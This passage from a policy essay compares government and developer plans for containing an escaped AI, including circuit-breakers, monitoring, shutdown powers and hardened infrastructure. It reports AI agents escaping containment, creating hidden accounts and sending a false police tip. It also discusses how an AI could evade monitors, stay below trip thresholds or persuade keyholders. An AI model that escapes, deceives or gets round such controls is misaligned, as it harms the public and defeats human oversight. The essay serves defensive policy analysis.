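| Intention to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether they could rule out a large effect, and concluded that any change in the share of donors was less than 5 percentage points.

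Merk and Wagner ran a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. They report in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* (2024) that messages about geoengineering made people neither more nor less willing to support a large environmental organisation than ordinary climate messages did. The exceptions were extreme messengers and extreme framings. Wagner says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that moral hazard or its opposite appears "if we dial up things to 1,000", but that sensible descriptions cause neither.

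Smaller studies disagree. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's summary, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, with the size of the drop depending on how geoengineering was described, while Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that it increased support for a carbon tax. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that a balanced account of an emergency remedy makes the public careless about prevention.

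However, the evidence doesn't rule out the small effects that matter for a weak plan. Five percentage points is a third of the roughly 15% who gave to a climate charity. A 2% fall in that share would be 0.3 points, and an experiment would need about 220,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Also, no one knows how much a fall in donations or public support would raise the probability of a disaster. The evidence is moderately reassuring about a plan that prevents a fifth of the loss, but is almost no help in judging one that prevents a fiftieth.

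### How far the climate evidence carries over

The participants in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment read about the risks of geoengineering as well as its benefits, but a minister who announces a kill switch will probably say little about copies of the AI that it can't reach. The announcement would then be closer to the extreme messages on Facebook that did have an effect.

People have also heard about climate change for decades, and many have firm opinions on it. Their views on AI regulation are probably less settled, and so easier to shift towards either complacency or alarm. The experiments measured what people did shortly after reading one text, whereas the carelessness in Alaska developed over years.

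The biggest problem is that the experiments tested the public. Wagner himself thinks public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". Corry (2025) makes a similar objection in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, a mailing-list discussion of a newer survey experiment. He finds it a huge leap to conclude from public attitudes that concerns about moral hazard shouldn't discourage research, because the public may not decide whether countries cut emissions.

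This objection is even stronger for AI, because a few developers decide how carefully to train, test and guard the most capable models, and a small number of officials check their work. Probably nothing happens if 2% of voters lose interest in AI safety, but the risk could rise considerably if one developer decides that a model is safe enough to release because governments have a playbook. Developers also have a financial reason to believe the playbook would work.

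Governments might become careless because they expect one another to act. Cherry and colleagues, who studied this collective version of moral hazard in a separate experiment, point out that a country that expects another to deploy geoengineering on its own might cut its emissions less or more. Similarly, a government that expects the United States to handle any rogue AI might see less need for rules of its own. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* mentions, as a political precedent, studies suggesting that humanitarian intervention can lead rebel groups to expect foreign help and choose riskier strategies, which increases the overall loss of life.

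However, people may overestimate how careless a plan will make others. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, although players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Officials who made this mistake about AI might withhold a useful plan for fear of complacency that would never have occurred.

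Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI containment plans. Running one on the public would be cheap, since Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's payments to participants can't have exceeded about £4,250. Asking people who approve model releases to judge the same test results with and without a government playbook in place would be harder but more useful. Until someone does this, the suspicion that such plans give developers false assurance is reasonable but has no direct evidence behind it.

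### Competition for money, experts and attention

The argument from diversion is that a specialist who spends a year writing a containment plan can't spend that year making models safer. This is true regardless of how having a plan affects people's attitudes.

Vermeer partly supports the critics. He found no reliable way to stop an AI that has spread around the world, so he concludes that preventing such a situation has "paramount importance". Gruetzemacher puts more weight on resilience, by which he means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that people can regain control and survive the measures needed to do so. He calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", whereas slowing AI development is contentious and nobody yet knows how to reliably align AI with human values.

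The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Vermeer also considers planning before a crisis essential, and Gruetzemacher reviewed his paper. Vermeer also did not compare the value of different preventive measures, so his conclusion doesn't show that a playbook would weaken them.

Critics can answer Gruetzemacher that resilience is easier because it requires little of AI developers. Power companies would pay for hand-operated switches and taxpayers would pay for food reserves, while a slowdown would cost the developers themselves. A legislature under pressure to act will tend to choose the measure that meets the least resistance, and can then claim that it has acted. This would be harmful even if money were plentiful, because politicians rarely feel they have to act on AI. They did after the Hugging Face attack, which led to the AI Kill Switch Act.

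However, Gruetzemacher's own paper suggests that resilience isn't so easy. He thinks food supply is probably the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. He also describes preparations for the escalating measures against a hostile AI as "politically expensive". He considers only the automatic circuit-breakers politically easy, and some of these do restrict AI developers and users. They include limits on how fast an AI may make decisions and points where it must wait for human approval, which help to prevent a loss of control as well as to stop one.

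Critics also have to show that the attention given to response plans would otherwise have gone to prevention, and there is little sign of this in the United States. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026) that bills on incident reporting and on frontier AI have stalled in Congress. An attempt to fast-track a kill-switch bill also failed in the Senate. If response were crowding out prevention, the kill-switch bill should have made progress while the others stalled. More likely, all of these bills face the same opposition to regulating AI.

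Public budgets also make it doubtful that money is the main constraint. According to Lee and Hedlin, CAISSI, the Commerce Department center that serves as the US government's main AI testing body, has $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Citing Stanford's AI Index, they add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. CAISSI's budget comes to about $250,000 per American model.

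Suppose a 30-person office to maintain a playbook would cost $10 million a year. If the US government took this money from CAISI, CAISI would lose two thirds of its main testing budget, and the critics would be right. But $10 million is trivial for the federal government. Britain spends six times as much on its institute as America does, with an economy about an eighth the size. The American figure is low because the government has chosen to keep it low, and abandoning the playbook wouldn't raise it. Proponents should still insist on separate funding, because the playbook and testing programmes look similar enough for a finance ministry to merge them.

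Experts are scarcer than money. Verifying an alarm about a rogue AI takes much the same knowledge as testing a model before release, and Lee and Hedlin point out that some Chinese agencies lack it. Legal authority is scarce too, since by their account many of the country's most experienced specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models.

The effect of moving experts from prevention to planning also depends on the quality of the plan. Suppose that a country has 100 specialists working on prevention and that each of them lowers the probability of a disaster by 0.2%. Moving ten of them to work on the plan raises the probability by about 2%. If the plan then prevents a fifth of the loss from a disaster, this is an excellent use of their time. If it prevents only a fiftieth, the benefit roughly cancels the added risk, and any false assurance the plan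 creates makes the country less safe than before.

### Drills, monitoring and reporting

Proponents can reply that working on a plan is a good way to discover that it would fail. In the crisis exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, for example, the players found that they lacked basic information about critical infrastructure. People who have been through such an exercise are unlikely to think that their government has the problem under control. Clarke similarly contrasts nuclear operators and airline pilots, who train in simulators, with the regulators in Alaska, who never demanded realistic tests of oil cleanup equipment.

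A tabletop discussion, though, can show whether officials agree, but not whether a cloud company can find a hidden model on its servers. In Alaska, a surprise drill would have revealed within an hour that the barge was unloaded, while a discussion might have missed it.

Organisations can also turn the lessons of an exercise or a disaster into another reassuring document. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that official "lessons learned" reports often serve to prove that somebody in authority has "done something", and have little to do with the real causes. Exercises reduce false assurance only if somebody outside the organisation sees what went wrong, and companies have even less reason than officials to publish bad results. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios,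 says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are privately rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks power, water or financial services. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The exercises reportedly also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. Preparing for that is sensible, but it helps the companies more directly than it helps anyone contain an AI.

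Proponents' best answer to the charge that planning diverts effort from prevention is that prevention and response both need monitoring and incident reporting. If a developer's monitoring detects that a model in training is trying to get around its restrictions, the developer can retrain the model before it escapes. If the model escapes anyway, the same monitoring raises the alarm. Likewise, other developers can use an incident report to fix the same flaw, and a foreign government can use it to learn what to look for on its own networks.

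Much of this is still missing. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could therefore have very little to transmit. A government that wants a working playbook has to close these gaps first, which would also strengthen prevention.

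Hardened infrastructure has other uses too. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences able to withstand a superintelligence would also protect people if a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company used one to seize power. But software for hunting a rogue AI and arrangements for closing the domain-name root are useful only after an escape, and they probably wouldn't stop a capable AI even then, so the diversion argument is strongest against them.

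Sometimes the demand for a credible plan prevents the danger directly. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American regulators required nuclear plants to have emergency plans for the surrounding population. In 1983, Suffolk County declared that residents could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant. After years of dispute, the owner agreed in 1989 to close the finished plant, which had never operated commercially. Clarke and Perrow use the Shoreham plan as an example of an unrealistic plan, but it also failed to reassure its audience. Officials on Long Island were willing to say that it wouldn't work, while regulators in Alaska approved Alyeska's oil spill plan.

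## Narrower plans that proponents offer in answer

A joint shutdown attracts so many objections partly because several governments would have to do something very difficult together during a crisis. Some more modest proposals would stop failures automatically at single sites, keep an AI on its developer's machines, give one government power over companies on its own territory, or strengthen power stations and food supplies so that a country can withstand both the AI and the shutdown.

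### Circuit-breakers

Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of a circuit-breaker from industries where problems can develop faster than people can respond. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Power grids disconnect automatically when their frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors have a rapid-shutdown system, called SCRAM, that activates when a measurement leaves its safe range. Engineers and regulators chose these triggers long in advance, so nobody has to authorize the response during an emergency.

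His escalating measures against a hostile AI, by contrast, need a decision at every step. He models them on the "escalation ladders" of the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. In nuclear strategy each step also signals resolve to the enemy, which matters less against an AI.

Circuit-breakers suit accidents in which many AI systems react to each other, as trading programs do in a sudden crash. Disconnecting the systems from each other may be enough to end such an accident. Gruetzemacher's example of this unplanned coordination is from January 2026, when agents gathered on Moltbook, a website for AI agents.

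This plan answers the speed objection better than any other, because the response doesn't have to wait for authorization and verification requires only a machine's reading. Its drawback is false alarms, and how much they matter depends on what one alarm shuts down. Suppose 1,000 data centers each have a breaker that trips by mistake once a year and takes half an hour to reset.

| Rule | Mistaken shutdowns in a year | Time each site is off in a year |
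|---|---|---|
| A breaker closes only its own site | 1,000, each at one site | 30 minutes |
| Any breaker closes every site | 1,000, everywhere | nearly 500 hours |
| A breaker closes its own site, and three in the same hour close every site | 1,000 at one site, about 2 everywhere | about 1.5 hours |

States might accept the rule that requires three breakers to trip, since no single faulty or dishonest alarm could shut everything down. But that protection depends on the mistakes being independent, and one bad software update could trip hundreds of breakers at once. Gruetzemacher's own sketch of a global circuit-breaker is vaguer. He mentions simultaneous shutdowns in several countries under protocols negotiated beforehand, which sounds like the playbook, except that a machine replaces the officials.

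A known threshold also changes behaviour. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the limit locked them in. A hostile AI would instead stay just under the limit.

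Gruetzemacher also counts "slow capture" as an accident. In slow capture, institutions come to depend on AI over many years while people lose the skills to manage without it. It is hard to see what would trip a breaker in this case, because no measurement ever changes suddenly.

When a breaker trips, the operator won't know at first whether an accident or an attack caused it, and Gruetzemacher concedes that his framework doesn't explain how to tell. The shutdown works either way. The quick reset is fine after an accident, but after an attack it is dangerous because it gives a hostile AI its connections back.

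### Containment at the developer

An AI is easiest to stop while it is still on the machines where its developer trains and tests it. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, mainly for this stage. The practices cover today's agents, although their title refers to "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

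The agencies' threshold for a control incident is far lower than their threshold for loss of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorized payments among the agencies' examples of control incidents. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The agencies exclude actions that an outsider tricked the agent into, such as by hiding instructions in a web page. That distinction helps investigators find the cause, but responders have to stop an agent before they know whether somebody tricked it.

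The practices cover an agent's whole run. Beforehand, operators give the agent only the access it needs, use machines once and then discard them, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. They look especially for ways to copy the model's weights or run the model unobserved. During the run, they monitor the agent at several levels, keep the logs out of its reach and set "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. If something goes wrong, they automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke their credentials. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies also want shutdown policies for monitor failures and tampering, which makes it harder for an agent to gain time by disabling its monitors.

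In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal server that was itself a kind of gateway, so a gateway helps only if it is secure and somebody watches it. The agencies seem to know this, because they tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The advice to discard machines after one use would more clearly have helped, because it would have removed what earlier agents had left behind for later ones.

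The agencies also advise against restarting until the operator has checked that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after only two days. A replay might not have prevented the second escape, because the agents used a different flaw. But rebuilding the environment and checking every layer of containment takes longer than two days, and might have exposed that flaw.

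If developers respond to an incident during training by penalizing the model for whatever their monitors caught, it may learn to avoid the monitors and keep the behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. Of the ten practices, this one is the most relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that an AI will hide until it is too late, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

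The practices offer less to outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, while he counts over 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an AI. He also reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. His company sells security, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but an organisation can hardly help contain an incident if it receives no warning.

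Participants at a NIST workshop in May, attended by more than 400 people, also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. Participants suggested revoking the agent's permissions everywhere instead of shutting down the machines it runs on. A host state would find this much easier to accept than closing a data center, but it fails if the agent has created accounts that nobody knows about, as OpenAI's agents did.

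Companies can ignore voluntary practices, but a National Law Review article predicts that these will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will shape contracts and insurance questionnaires. The article also advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. That is normal legal advice, but it could keep the findings from the other developers and governments that need them.

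Containment at the developer stops working once the weights leave the developer's control, so it offers no protection against an openly released model.

### An international body for containment failures

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want frontier models to be under independent oversight and, at first, "air-gapped", meaning physically separate from outside networks. According to Arab48, they also want mandatory reporting of containment failures, with the reports published later.

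A government that joined the proposed body would have to accept inspections and reports, but the body would not shut anything down. Joining would be a much smaller sacrifice than turning off servers that the country's hospitals use. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares the registry to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He adds that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

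Aviation also shows that the scientists would have to add some protection for prompt reporting to the registry. International rules tell air-accident investigators to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame, which makes people more willing to talk. Without such protection, an AI company that reports a failure can expect lawsuits and bad headlines, much as South Africa faced travel bans after it reported Omicron.

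A good registry would also help officials verify a foreign warning, because they could compare it with earlier cases. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how people detected and stopped it, and the conditions for resuming work. Regulators and affected companies would get the technical details in confidence, and the public would get a summary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already monitors AI incidents, but it gathers them from news reports and so misses failures in private tests.

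Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than existential danger. The letter partly supports this view, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes its description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, standards and a registry are an even better remedy, because better engineering can fix these failures. The disagreement matters more for later systems, since a standard that prevents careless mistakes may not contain an AI that is trying to escape.

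An air gap is also temporary. Much of what customers pay for requires a connection, and the scientists accept this, asking for common practices on when to allow one. The air gap would mostly provide protection during testing, when developers know least about the model.

So far the letter has no legal force, and governments disagree about the need for it. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. In September, Canada's AI minister and his G7 counterparts discussed a different body, which would assess models. Two days before the scientists published their letter, the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, so international testing evidently still depends on what the US government allows.

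### National shutdown powers

Voluntary containment doesn't help if a company refuses to stop its model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress received in July, is meant for this case but doesn't appear to have become law.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

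Either the company or a government department could decide when to stop a model, but both options have a defect. A company loses money when it stops its own model, so it may wait too long. A department can overrule the company, but it could also use that power against a company that had criticized the president. One compromise would let the department act at once but make its order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it, which would limit abuse without delaying the response.

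Deciding what the order should shut off is harder than it sounds. An order to a developer can be too broad, as the US directive against two Anthropic models was, and still miss the copies that matter if the AI has moved to rented servers elsewhere. To reach those copies, the law would also have to cover data centers, as the amendment that the British government rejected would have done, and shutting down a data center would harm its other customers.

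The evidence needed to justify a shutdown depends on what is shut off. Suppose a shutdown would prevent a rogue AI from causing a $10 billion loss. Pausing one model for a day costs $10 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. Closing a cloud region costs $5 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. A law with the same trigger for both will be too slow to pause models or too quick to close cloud regions. A better law would give officials wide discretion over short pauses and require strong evidence for anything that affects other people's computers.

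National powers are more useful in some countries than in others. An American law would cover much of the world's computing power and the companies that train most of the leading models, while most other countries could act only against copies running on their territory.

### Hardening infrastructure

Gruetzemacher's idea of relying on limits that an AI can't get around builds on work at RAND. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argued there in 2025 that people may be able to build practical safeguards that hold even against a superintelligence. They drew on another RAND paper from the same year, in which Geist and Moon looked for limits that no intelligence can overcome.

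Secret messages illustrate the idea:

1. Two people share a random key that is as long as their message, and they use it only once.
2. The sender combines the message with the key, and an AI intercepts the result.
3. Every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, because for each one there is a key that would have produced it.

The AI can't work out the message without the key, however clever it is, because the information isn't there. It has to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over, and either attempt may fail and expose the AI.

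Physical limits work in the same way. A metal enclosure blocks radio signals, and removing a cable stops messages from being sent over it. A cable that carries only 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to move a terabyte of weights, but it could carry a page of instructions in well under a minute. It would therefore keep a large model from copying itself elsewhere, but the model could still send instructions out.

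Defenders can make persuasion less likely to succeed by requiring several keyholders to agree. Suppose people have shut down 1,000 power stations and an AI wants to restart one. It has a 30% chance of persuading each keyholder, independently of the others, and each keyholder is available 95% of the time.

| Keyholders who must agree | AI succeeds at a given station | AI succeeds at one or more of 1,000 | All keyholders available |
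|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | practically certain | 95% |
| 3 | 2.7% | practically certain | 86% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 91% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.6% | 60% |

Requiring five keyholders makes a single station very safe, but the AI would still probably find a weak station somewhere. However, about 700 of the first 1,000 people it approached would refuse, and any of them could raise the alarm. Requiring more keyholders slows ordinary restarts but needn't delay a shutdown, because a station can let any one keyholder switch it off and require all of them to switch it back on.

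A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that Vermeer and Heitzenrater underestimate the difficulty. The critic argues that humans have already defeated many of the safeguards the two authors consider promising, so there is little reason to expect these to stop a superintelligence. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers with no internet connection in an Iranian nuclear facility. Somebody carried it in, probably on USB drives, so it didn't break any physical limit. The example still supports the critic's argument, because in practice every air gap also depends on what people do.

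The critic also objects that weapons, water, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars would all need protection, and that checking so many systems repeatedly could take years, which is far too long if AI improves quickly. A superintelligence might still invent an attack that nobody had prepared for. It is also unclear whether governments would pay for any of this while many officials doubt the danger.

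These objections are persuasive against the claim that hardening could make the world safe from a superintelligence. They are weaker against hardening the most important systems, because each system that defenders secure removes one of the AI's options, even if others remain. Gruetzemacher recommends starting with the easiest cases. He would also regulate genetic engineering equipment, since many AI takeover scenarios involve an engineered disease. Such regulation would hinder terrorists too. But he accepts that many of these measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them worldwide. An AI that can't get a pathogen made in one country may order it from another.

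### Making a shutdown survivable

Governments can also reduce the harm their own emergency measures cause. Gruetzemacher wants them to secure supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders are willing to order a shutdown when they need one. He points out that cold countries would be particularly vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of preparation, but the public doesn't know whether its plans would be adequate for a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher suspects they might not be, judging by similar plans for keeping the government running after a disaster.

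In the earlier example, a month-long power cut ordered twelve hours after the AI's escape would have averted an expected loss of €600 billion at a cost of €1,440 billion. If reserves reduced the harm from the power cut by 60%, it would cost €576 billion and be worth ordering straight away. Reserves therefore allow a faster response as well as reducing harm, because they make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

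They may also be good value. If stocks of food, medicine and fuel cost €5 billion and would halve the harm of such a power cut, they are worth the money when the chance of ever needing them exceeds 0.7%. They would also help in storms, wars and ordinary blackouts like Spain's.

Gruetzemacher lists backup power infrastructure among his priorities. Power needs more care than food because a grid that is harder to disable also keeps an AI's data centers running. Generators at hospitals and water pumps avoid this problem because they keep people alive while the grid is off.

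Leaders who think a shutdown is survivable may also order one too readily. If reserves halve the harm from each shutdown but officials then cut the power three times as often, the country is worse off unless the extra shutdowns stop real threats. This is a reason to agree on the conditions for a shutdown when planning the reserves.

The table compares the plans on the five objections, assuming that governments and companies carry them out reasonably well.

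| Plan | Speed | An AI that anticipates | State compliance | Harm in use | Weakened prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-breakers | Very good, no authorization needed | Poor, it can stay below the threshold | Good if each operator controls its own | Small at one site, large if linked carelessly | Little risk, speed limits also prevent accidents |
| Containment at the developer | Good while the AI is still there | Fair, if monitors are secure | No foreign consent needed, but voluntary | Small, mostly lost research time | Little risk, most of it is prevention |
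| International standards and registry | No direct help in an emergency | Fair, other developers can fix known flaws | Easier than a shutdown, but states must require reports | Very small | Little risk |
| National shutdown powers | Fair, no help with detection | Poor once copies are elsewhere | Good at home, none abroad | Depends on the scope of the order | Some risk of false assurance |
| Hardened infrastructure | Good if finished before the escape | Best of the six, but only where it exists | Fair, one country can start alone | Small, some operations get slower | Some risk if people think it covers everything |
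| Food, medicine and power reserves | Indirect, early action is easier to justify | None | Good, complying costs a state less | Greatly reduced | Some risk of shutdowns ordered too lightly |
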